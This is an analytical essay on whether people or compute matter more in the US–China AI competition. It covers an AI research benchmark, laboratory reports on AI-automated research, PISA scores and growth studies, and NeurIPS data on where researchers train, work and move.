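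Extra thinking also replaced some compute. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 when set to reason briefly, 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at the maximum. Having it think more between experiments raised total costs by 53% and improved its compute efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the confidence interval for that improvement includes zero. If thought and compute were perfect complements, none of these settings would have made a difference, so an elasticity of substitution of zero looks wrong for work on one chip.

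TasteVal's results might not carry over to frontier research. Its tasks need one chip and usually return a score within ten minutes, whereas a near-frontier experiment may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Two models' scores roughly halved on versions of four tasks that left out the scoring formula, which is closer to real research, but the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The test also gives participants their problem, so it doesn't measure skill at choosing one.

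Skill also affected the quality of the final result less than the speed of reaching it. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the best experts. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component that was new to the literature. Most combined known methods.

If skill multiplies compute, as the test assumes, Chinese researchers would have to be about seven times as efficient with their experiments as American researchers to offset the American advantage in chips. Differences of that size exist between AI models but seem unlikely between the average researchers of two countries that train many of the same people. As AI models take over the design of experiments, research efficiency will depend more on the models' skill. GLM 5.3, the best Chinese model in the test, scored 0.59, about a quarter of Opus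 5.5's score, though the margins of error are wide. Laboratories that have to rely on the weaker models would be at a disadvantage in both skill and compute.

### When AI does part of the research

Reports from AI laboratories offer tentative support for the view that ideas matter more than chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took far fewer, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a discussion of the announcement on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a reader pointed out that the largest models may have used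 more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

By a rough calculation, such a training run is small beside the rest of a laboratory's computing. At $2.50 per hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $175 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One run at that limit would account for about 2% of that quarter's bill.

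The rest goes to serving users and to research, which produces the better algorithms. Kaplan therefore also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His evidence supports the claim that algorithms matter more than training compute, but not the claim that people matter more than compute.

Some of what is called algorithmic progress is work on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published language-model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The models took at most 10^19 operations to train, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 in Kaplan's account, and the experiments covered only the first stage of training.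 Within those limits, the result supports the case for human capital, because collecting and filtering text takes judgment. But it does not point to an advantage for any one country, since all the recipes and text collections were public.

AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Jaffe and Sherburn cite research in which agents were nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on optimization tasks near the frontier, and reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI is automating much of their internal research. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt.

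METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. News coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified this to Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's uncertainty was considerable, and much of the evidence allowed more than one interpretation. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The removal is weak evidence that know-how is valuable, since a company whose lead rested only on its chips would have less reason to hide its methods.

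Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's attribution of 80% of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that counting the added chips reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, though he says his conclusion does not depend on it.

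Under the formula, if labor and research compute both double, progress doubles too, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale). AI accounts for at most the other 55%, less whatever newly hired people contributed. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If research compute grew as fast, it would raise the pace of progress by a factor of 1.9 in a year with no other change. Part of any such increase only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the calculation does not rule out a contribution from AI. The doubling METR found is therefore compatible with very different views of what AI contributed. Applied to the United States and China, Greenblatt's weights give an American lead of 2.2 to 1.

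These reports suggest that AI makes some researchers less valuable and others more valuable. On some well-specified tasks, agents can already match experts at far lower cost, and laboratories often give such tasks to junior staff. A country with a very large number of newly trained researchers loses some of its advantage when agents running on chips do that work instead. Choosing problems and judging whether results are meaningful remain harder for AI, and people who do these well can now direct far more work.

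Human researchers also still limit how fast research can accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining progress. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress could sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress could sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

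Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its compute (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company is concerned about AI moving from collaborating on research to leading it, for example by deciding its direction. AI would then take over the part of the job where human judgment now matters most.

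### What researchers ask for and what laboratories buy

Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. About 90% credited specialized talent for the success of their work, and 52% credited large amounts of compute. About half said that if their budget doubled, they would spend it on hiring.

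The survey is now dated, and it covered AI research as a whole at a time when few people worked on frontier models. Respondents may also have given their own skill too much credit for their success, as people tend to do. The answers about a doubled budget are harder to dismiss, but they reflect the prices that each researcher faced. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, and only about $100 of that went on renting the chip. At that scale, compute costs so little compared with labor that hiring another colleague is the obvious way to spend extra money.

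*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and computing hardware for 47% to 67%. Anthropic's 2025 budget, described earlier, was weighted further toward compute, which took at least 59% of the company's combined spending on salaries and on research and training compute.

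The budget-share method of Douglas and Verstyuk would give compute a weight of at least 0.59 instead of 0.20. With that weight, the American lead over China in research output is at least 3.0 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1. The method assumes companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price, which Chinese companies cannot do with advanced chips. Their spending on compute would therefore understate how much they value it.

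Compute's rising share of laboratory spending does not show whether people and compute are substitutes or complements. If they substitute easily, laboratories buy more compute because it has become cheap, and if they are complements, laboratories buy more because each experiment has become larger and more expensive. Whitfill and Wu faced the same ambiguity in their data.

Large compute budgets have also raised pay for the best researchers. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Such sums go to very few people, and Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate.

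Such an offer can still make financial sense. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to almost $40 billion a year. If research and training still took 60% of it, as in 2025, a researcher whose judgment made that compute 1% more productive would be worth about $240 million a year to the company. The same researcher would be worth a tenth as much to a laboratory with a tenth of the compute. Laboratories with the most compute can therefore justify the highest offers, and part of their apparent advantage in talent may result from their advantage in compute.

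## School test scores, economic growth and AI output

AI laboratories compete for a few thousand specialists. A broader claim about human capital is that a country's success depends on the skills of its whole population, and that school tests measure those skills well enough to predict that success. When American students did poorly on PISA in the early 2000s, delegations travelled to Finland to learn from its schools, according to the American education news site Chalkbeat. The best evidence for the claim comes from the economists Eric Hanushek of Stanford University and Ludger Woessmann of the University of Munich. Their work is about economic growth, not AI, but people who expect school results to decide the AI race often rely on the same reasoning.

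### Fifty countries over forty years

Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, tried to explain why income per person grew faster in some countries than in others between 1960 and 2000. They measured human capital by what students had learned, averaging each country's mathematics and science scores from 12 international tests held between 1964 and 2003. Economists had usually measured it in years of schooling, which treats a year in a Peruvian school as equal to a year in a Japanese one.

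The tests varied in difficulty, and different countries took part each time. Only the United States took all of them, so Hanushek and Woessmann used American national test results to link one year's test to another's. They also assumed that the score gaps between 13 rich countries with long-established school systems had stayed about the same size. This gave them a scale like PISA's, with an OECD average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

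They then fitted this equation to 50 countries:

annual growth (%) = a + b × (test score ÷ 100) + c × (years of schooling in 1960) + d × (income per person in 1960)

The equation includes income because poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones. With schooling and income alone, it explained 25% of the variation in growth. Adding test scores raised this to 73%, and years of schooling then made almost no difference. The estimate of b was 1.98, so of two countries equally rich in 1960, the one that scored 100 points higher grew about two percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would make it 2.2 times as rich as the other.

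Hanushek and Woessmann repeated the estimate with many other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Countries | Extra annual growth per 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 50 | 1.98 |
| Comparing only countries within the same region | 50 | 1.67 |
| Allowing for open trade and secure property rights | 47 | 1.27 |
| Without East Asia | 40 | 1.30 |
| Richer half of countries in 1960 | 25 | 1.29 |
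| Poorer half of countries in 1960 | 25 | 2.29 |
| Growth in 1960–1980 only | 50 | 1.52 |
| Growth in 1980–2000 only | 50 | 3.00 |

Every estimate is positive and statistically significant, which is unusual in this kind of research, but the size of the effect is less certain. It shrinks by about a third when East Asia is excluded and is much smaller among countries that were already rich.

Hanushek and Woessmann also examined whether a country gains more by teaching everyone the basics or by producing what they call "rocket scientists". They measured the share of students scoring above 400 points, which they treat as basic literacy and numeracy, and the share above 600, which is close to PISA's Level 5. In the median country, 86% of students scored above 400 and 5% above 600. Having 10 percentage points more students with basic skills was associated with 0.3 percentage points more annual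 growth, and having 10 percentage points more top performers was associated with 1.3 percentage points more.

The second figure is weaker support for investing in the best students than it looks, because a ten-point rise would triple the median country's share of them. With a more realistic rise of ten points in the basic share or 2.5 in the top share, the gain in growth is about 0.3 points either way. The two shares also reinforce each other, perhaps because scientists' ideas are of little use without workers who can apply them.

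The more important finding for AI is that top performers made the biggest difference to growth in countries far behind the richest. Hanushek and Woessmann think skilled people in such countries speed up the adoption of foreign technology. In a separate analysis of OECD members, they found that differences in basic skills explained growth better than differences in advanced skills. Their evidence for the importance of top students is therefore weakest in countries that invent new technology. Their later work has continued to focus on basic skills. *Global Universal Basic Skills* (Gust, Hanushek and Woessmann, 2022) estimates the share of children who lack them in 159 countries with 98% of the world's population.

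### Whether better scores cause growth

Countries with good schools may have honest governments or cultures that value hard work, and these could produce both the scores and the growth. Growth could also pay for better schools. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule out these explanations in several ways, each with its own weakness.

Hanushek and Woessmann tested whether better schooling raises growth by looking only at differences in scores that came from how countries organize their schools. For example, the Catholic Church opposed state schooling in the nineteenth century, so countries with many Catholics in 1900 tend to have more private schools today, and competition from private schools seems to raise scores. If those countries also grew faster than others, after allowing for how many Catholics they had in 1970, better schooling is a likely reason. Hanushek and Woessmann made six estimates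 of this kind, using features such as national exit exams, teachers' pay and local control of teaching, and found effects of between 1.7 and 3.9 points of growth. However, governments competent enough to run national exams may also manage their economies well, a concern Hanushek and Woessmann acknowledge. Some of the samples are also very small, with only 19 countries in the estimate based on private school enrolment.

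Their most convincing evidence comes from immigrants to the United States, because everyone in the comparison works in the same economy. Among about 259,000 workers who had finished their education before arriving, those from countries with test scores one standard deviation higher earned about 16% more. Among about 51,000 immigrants who attended only American schools, their home country's scores made no difference to earnings. If culture or family attitudes explained the link, it should have appeared in both groups.

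This is good evidence that schools in high-scoring countries teach skills that employers pay for, but weaker evidence about national growth. A 16% rise in pay happens once, while two extra points of growth a year for 40 years would more than double a country's income. The growth estimates can be right only if skilled workers also make other people more productive, for instance by spreading new technology, and the immigrant data cannot show whether they do.

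Hanushek and Woessmann also compared changes over time in 15 OECD countries. Where scores improved, as in Canada, Finland and the Netherlands, growth tended to speed up, and trends in scores explained 38% of the differences in growth trends. Comparing each country with itself removes the influence of any national trait that stays constant. But the tests measured children, and most of the workforce had left school long before, so Hanushek and Woessmann had to assume that the trends they observed had already been under way for years. One reason to doubt this is that, in their own data, trends in scores between 1999 and 2009 had no significant relationship with the earlier ones.

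### The dispute over timing

The best-known critics, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye, objected in *The Cost of Ignorance Revisited* (2017) that Hanushek and Woessmann had compared test scores from 1964 to 2003 with economic growth from 1960 to 2000. A 14-year-old who took a test in 1999 cannot have contributed to growth in the 1970s. If skills cause growth, the scores should predict growth in a later period, once the students make up a large part of the workforce.

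Komatsu and Rappleye used the same countries, data and methods as the original study and reproduced its strong relationship for 1960 to 2000, when test scores explained 57% of the variation in growth. For growth from 1995 to 2014, the same scores explained 10%. They concluded that the original result was probably "sheer coincidence". In other work, Komatsu found little evidence that test scores explain the economic rise of South Korea and Singapore, which the OECD and the World Bank often cite as examples.

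Hanushek and Woessmann had foreseen part of this criticism. Their 2012 paper also uses only scores from before 1985 to predict growth between 1980 and 2000, and the effect rises to 3.78 points. This answers the simplest version of the reverse causation objection, since growth in the 1990s cannot have raised scores in the 1970s, though only 25 countries had scores that old. They also note that countries that spend more on schools do not reliably get better results, so growth is unlikely to have raised scores through school spending. They found similar results when they extended the growth data to 2009. But the extended data still includes the decades before 1995 that produced the original finding, so it does not answer Komatsu and Rappleye's objection about the later period. In *TINA comes to European Education?*, Komatsu and Rappleye complained that nobody had responded to their work, while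 the European Commission had published a new report by Hanushek and Woessmann that valued a 25-point rise in scores across the European Union at €71 trillion.

Komatsu and Rappleye are right that the relationship depends on the period, which makes 80-year forecasts hard to defend. But calling the relationship a coincidence goes too far. Explaining 10% of the variation across 50 countries requires a correlation of about 0.32, which would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The years from 1995 to 2014 also include the Asian financial crisis and the 2008 global crash, and growth over 20 years is a noisier measure than growth over 40.

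These findings could be reconciled if good schools help poor countries catch up but do less for them afterwards. Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had high scores, were poor in 1960 and were much richer by 1995. Japan also had high scores, but its economy barely grew for much of the later period. Hanushek and Woessmann found larger effects in poorer countries, which fits this explanation, but the strong effect they found for 1980 to 2000 fits it less well. If this explanation is correct, test scores better predict which countries will adopt existing technology quickly than which will be first to build something new.

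### What PISA 2025 found

The OECD released its latest PISA results, covering more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, on September 8, 2026. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) lists mean mathematics scores of 612 for the Chinese jurisdictions of Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang (B-S-J-Z), 563 for Singapore, 525 for Japan, 522 for South Korea, 488 for the United Kingdom and 463 for the United States. The OECD average was also 463.

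OECD average scores in mathematics, reading and science were all the lowest on record in 2025. Since 2015, the average had fallen by 22 points in mathematics and 28 in reading, more than a year's learning in each, but by only seven in science. The United States rose six places in mathematics, to 27th, even though its score fell by two points, because other countries' scores fell further.

Weak students account for much of the decline. In science, the lowest-scoring tenth of students in OECD countries did worse than in any earlier test, while the scores of the highest-scoring tenth have been stable since 2006. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles reached 259 points, the widest that PISA has recorded. In mathematics, the gap grew by about eight points in three years. The average share of top performers in mathematics fell by about two percentage points in a decade, but headlines about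 falling averages overstate the decline among the students most likely to become AI researchers. In the United States, the science gap exceeds 290 points, and the share of top performers in science has grown since 2015. Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, described the country as combining "excellence with inequality", according to the American research group NCEE.

PISA 2025 also included a new test in which students write simple programs and build computer models. It is closer to AI work than the other tests, and the ranking is different. Macao scored 572, Singapore 563 and B-S-J-Z 560, although the four Chinese jurisdictions in B-S-J-Z led Singapore by 49 points in mathematics. American students scored 513, above the OECD average of 500.

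The B-S-J-Z result of 612 covers four rich jurisdictions with about 200 million people, or one in seven Chinese, rather than China as a whole.

The American PISA result comes from 4,625 students in 144 schools, and participation fell short of PISA's standards. Schools also excluded too many students from the test. The OECD calculated that, in the most extreme case, missing schools could have moved the American results by about 15% of a standard deviation in either direction, and missing students by about 16%. Each is roughly 15 points, or most of a year's learning. Albania was the only other participant whose results came with a comparable warning, according to Chalkbeat.

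### A high average or a large number of students

Multiplying each country's share of top performers by its number of 15-year-olds extends the earlier comparison of the United States and Singapore to other countries.

| Country | Mean score in mathematics | Share of top performers | 15-year-olds | Number of top performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 563 | 37% | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Japan | 525 | 22% | 1.07 million | 235,000 |
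| South Korea | 522 | 23% | 445,000 | 102,000 |
| United Kingdom | 488 | about 11% | 790,000 | 87,000 |
| United States | 463 | 8% | 3.58 million | 286,000 |

The American figure for 15-year-olds is the OECD's count of the students its sample represents. The other figures are births in 2009, when most of the students were born, so they don't account for migration and include some teenagers who are not in school. The British share is an estimate based on 2022, when Britain's mean score was almost the same.

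The United States has the lowest mean score in the table but the most top performers. It has 19 times as many as Singapore, and would still have seven times as many if every 15-year-old in Singapore reached Level 5. South Korea would have to raise its share of top performers from 23% to 64% to match the US total.

The American lead over Japan is less secure. If scores follow a bell curve, a bias of up to 15% of a standard deviation in either direction could put the true American share anywhere from about 6% to 10.5%, or 215,000 to 375,000 students. At the lower end, Japan would be ahead.

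The choice of threshold matters even more. Level 5 in mathematics starts at about 607 points, a good result but far below the ability of a leading researcher. If scores follow a bell curve that matches each country's mean and share of top performers, about 53,000 Japanese students score above 700 points, compared with only 37,000 Americans, although Japan has less than a third as many 15-year-olds. A high average helps more at higher thresholds because the share of students who pass shrinks much faster in a country with a low average. Real scores may not follow the curve that far out, and PISA has few questions hard enough to separate the very best students. Population size outweighs a high average at Level 5, but it may not do so among the most gifted students.

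China has both advantages. In B-S-J-Z, 54% of students reach Level 5 or above in mathematics, so the four jurisdictions would need about 530,000 students of this age, or one in every 380 inhabitants, to match the American number of top performers. In the United States, students of this age make up about one in every 95 people. Unless the four jurisdictions have remarkably few teenagers, they have more top performers than the whole United States, even without the rest of China.

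### From economic growth to AI models

Hanushek and Woessmann explain growth in income per person, using the average skill of a population and the shares of students above certain marks. These measures don't depend on a country's size, so Singapore can be richer per person than the United States with about a twentieth as many top students. Building a frontier model depends on the total number of chips and researchers a laboratory can assemble, regardless of how many other people live in the country. Findings about income per person therefore can't be applied directly to competition between countries in AI.

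Building the leading models also takes only a few thousand people. If the past 30 years' cohorts resembled the latest one, Singapore would have over 400,000 working-age people who had reached Level 5 at school, and the United States would have more than eight million. Both countries therefore have plenty of people who were good at mathematics at 15. The shortage is of people who went on to a doctorate, got access to large numbers of chips and learned to run experiments on them, and raising a national average score by 20 points would do little to relieve it.

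School test scores could also affect AI through wealth, since richer countries can buy more chips. Hanushek and Woessmann consider a 25-point improvement in scores plausible for a country that reforms its schools well, and Poland achieved it in about a decade. On their main estimate, this adds about half a percentage point to annual growth once the whole workforce has been through the better schools. After 40 more years, the country would be about 22% richer than it would otherwise be. The United States already has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so the gain from better schools would be small compared with the gap in chips, even on a generous estimate.

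The growth evidence is more relevant to the everyday use of AI. Using a new technology well across a whole economy resembles economic catch-up, for which broad skills seem to matter most. If so, the record share of weak students in rich countries is a greater concern than the ranking at the top. This inference calls for caution, because Hanushek and Woessmann's data end before businesses had useful AI to adopt, and Komatsu and Rappleye found that adults' skills explained at most 4% of the differences in growth between countries.

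The finding about immigrants may be the most useful one for AI laboratories. Immigrants educated in high-scoring countries earned more in the United States because of the skills they brought with them. An American laboratory that hires someone schooled in Shanghai or Seoul benefits from Chinese or Korean teaching, so American test scores are a poor guide to the talent it can draw on.

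## Where AI researchers train, work and move

Analysts study a country's supply of AI researchers by counting them, by following individual careers and, less often, by finding cases where chance determined who could move.

### Where elite researchers study and work

For their Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang traced about 40% of the researchers who wrote the 5,823 papers at NeurIPS 2025 from their first degree to their current employer. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools processed the data, and people checked the results.

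| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there, 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| Work there, 2025 | 34% | 41% |
| Worked there, 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| Retention rate, 2025 | 89% | 69% |
| Net gain or loss | +2,145 | −1,729 |

The retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work there. It was 77% in South Korea, 60% in Europe and, in 2022, 57% in China.

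China's share of the world's elite researchers grew by 14 points in three years. About half of the growth came from more elite researchers having taken their first degree in China (57%, up from 46%), and about half from a larger share of those graduates working there. Chinese-trained researchers working in China rose from 26% of the world total to 39%. If only the share with Chinese first degrees had changed, they would have reached 32%.

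That 39% is almost all of China's 41%, so only about 3% of the elite researchers in China took their first degree in another country, compared with about two-thirds of those in the United States. The American share therefore depends much more on foreign universities than the Chinese share does.

China produces 4.4 times as many elite researchers as the United States, but it also has a little over four times as many people, so the two countries produce them at about the same rate per head. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), so the United States awarded slightly more per head. The comparison is rough because a Chinese student who earns a bachelor's degree in the United States counts as American-trained.

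### Two figures that look like yearly migration

Ma and Yang describe the United States as having a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025", but the figure reflects decades of moves by people now at every stage of their careers, not one year's migration. Of the 10,280 researchers in the sample, 34% (about 3,500) work in the United States and 13% (about 1,340) took their first degree there. The difference is about 2,160, which matches the published figure allowing for rounding. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,690. Both figures cover only the 40% of authors who were traced.

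News reports have also misread the study's best-known figure, a ratio of 30 to 1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) presents it as 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one who "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. But the ratio compares two groups of people by where they are now, however long ago they moved. Ma and Yang worded the 2022 version as 46 people of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China, where origin means the country of a person's first degree.

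Yang Zhilin, for example, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China in 2023 to found the AI company Moonshot AI. He made the journey that the newspapers describe, but the ratio excludes him because he has a Chinese first degree and works in China. The retention rate also counts him as someone China kept.

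The ratio is also imprecise because it depends on so few people. About 1,800 people in the sample have a Chinese first degree and work outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 people with American first degrees working in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller. If it was about the size of the 2019 sample, which had 675 authors, the 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 rested on about three people, and the apparent fall from 46 to 30 could be chance.

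### Other counts of researchers

| Count | People included | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | NeurIPS authors | 34% of total | 41% of total |
| Digital Science | Active AI researchers | 14,000 | 51,000 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | AI authors and inventors | 220,520 | Not covered |

Digital Science, a research data company, finds 3.6 times as many AI researchers in China as in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more than America, Britain and Europe combined. Using Digital Science's ratio instead of Carnegie's in the earlier formula that gave researchers and compute equal weight would cut the American lead in research output from 2.4 times to 1.4 times.

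Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics, counts 16 times as many people in the United States as Digital Science does. Its data come from a company called Zeki, which also counts people who have released data or models. Nearly a quarter of the people Zeki counts in the United States either have no degree above a bachelor's or have an unclassified education. The report says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data leave out China, so the comparison covers only the rest of the world.

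The Economist found that 51% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to 凤凰网, whereas Ma and Yang found 57% for the same conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the Economist's measure as where researchers began their careers, which may not always be where they took their first degree. Both counts show the same trend and China as the largest source of researchers, but the six-point difference between them is almost as large as China's lead over the United States as the place where researchers work.

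### Weaknesses of the NeurIPS count

Ma and Yang's earlier edition used a small random sample of authors, while the 2025 edition uses everyone whose full career history they could trace. With 10,280 people, chance would move the results by only about a percentage point. The greater risk is that researchers who fill in complete profiles differ from those who don't. The United States would still be the largest employer of elite researchers if it led China by more than about four points among the 60% of authors whom Ma and Yang did not trace.

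The 2022 baseline is also uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report from the original 2022 study that 42% of the authors worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Ma and Yang give 46% and 27% for that year. If the American share started at 42%, it fell by eight points by 2025 instead of twelve. A random sample of about 700 people has a margin of error of nearly four points, so neither baseline is precise, but China overtook the United States with either one.

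The meaning of "elite" has also changed, because NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025. The share of sampled authors working at American institutions fell from 59% to 34% over the same period. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, the number working in the United States still more than doubled.

The most serious weakness of using author counts to measure frontier capability is that the laboratories building the strongest models publish little. In 2025, the institutions with the most NeurIPS authors were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, whereas Google had been first in 2022. The AI Index attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to a university. Peking University may have risen because Chinese universities improved, because Google published less, or both.

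China's lead in the sample, scaled up to all 25,677 authors, is about 1,640 people. The United States still has the larger group if its companies employ at least that many more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do. This is quite possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, though many of them do not do research.

Partial data suggests that these companies vary greatly in how much they rely on Chinese universities. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. According to a leaked list that 凤凰网 describes, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. In 2019, 27% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and Ma and Yang report that this share rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

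### Staying in America and no longer arriving

Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, exactly 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at American institutions that year. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn and personal websites to look up where those 100 people were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the 41 worked for the seven largest American technology firms. The departure rate was only about 2% a year, despite visa delays, criminal cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and very few flights between the two countries. This rate is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese doctoral graduates stayed for the long term.

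With 100 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by headquarters location, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as working for an American institution. Six years may also be too short to see everyone who will return. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025), which covers all fields of science, found that Indian scientists who return from abroad typically do so 12 to 14 years into their careers.

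A headcount weighs all ten departures equally, but some of the people who left were very influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot, whose Kimi models are now among the strongest open-weight models in the world.

The high rate of staying is compatible with Ma and Yang's finding that a growing majority of Chinese-trained researchers work in China, because the two studies describe different people. In 2019, 56% of Chinese-trained authors at the conference studied or worked at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2025, 69% worked in China. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, at least seven in eight of the Chinese-trained authors in 2025 had not published there in 2019, so the 69% mostly reflects where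 newcomers chose to work.

The Chinese-trained share of America's researchers rose even though a smaller fraction of Chinese graduates moved there, because China now trains so many that the smaller fraction is still more people.

The AI Index offers further evidence of fewer arrivals, though its measure can't separate fewer arrivals from more departures. It reports net flow, the number of AI authors and inventors who move to a country minus the number who leave, averaged over 12 months. The American figure fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, the country's net gain fell from about 3,900 people a year at the peak to about 300 now, compared with a stock of 220,520. The data may also miss the largest flow, because Zeki doesn't track people in China.

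People who came to the United States before 2020 are now the professors and senior engineers who direct research, so a shortage of newcomers would take years to weaken American laboratories. The shortage might not show in model rankings for some time.

Recent graduates may also be less likely to stay in the United States than the 2019 group. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told a reporter, for an article carried by KrASIA, that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30% went back to China. One student's impression is weak evidence, but 30% is a much higher rate of return than Sheehan and Zhuang found.

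### The careers of DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek, whose R1 model unsettled American technology investors in January 2025, lists many authors on its papers, so researchers can study the staff of a frontier laboratory. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, took the publication records and employers of 211 authors from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors.

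Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation and were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that China can now produce frontier researchers without American help, and that American institutions train people who then leave.

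The first conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from the data, because everyone in the sample had worked with a Chinese company. Almost anyone in it who had studied in the United States would have gone back to China, just as almost every Chinese-trained researcher in a sample of Google's staff would have left China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers who were in the United States in 2019, which is the right group for estimating how many leave, and found that only 10% had gone to China.

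Some of the career histories are also doubtful. Zegart and Johnston's 2025 study lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the researchers who had moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. It also places current DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and other medical institutions. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex has merged the records of different people who share a name, a common problem when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Such errors would give foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the true share with careers entirely in China is probably above 53.5%.

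But experience abroad may be more common at the top of DeepSeek. Johnston and Zegart's Key Team is the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers, and only ten of them had careers recorded entirely in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* says a team educated entirely in China built DeepSeek's model, which is an overstatement unless nearly all the recorded foreign affiliations are errors.

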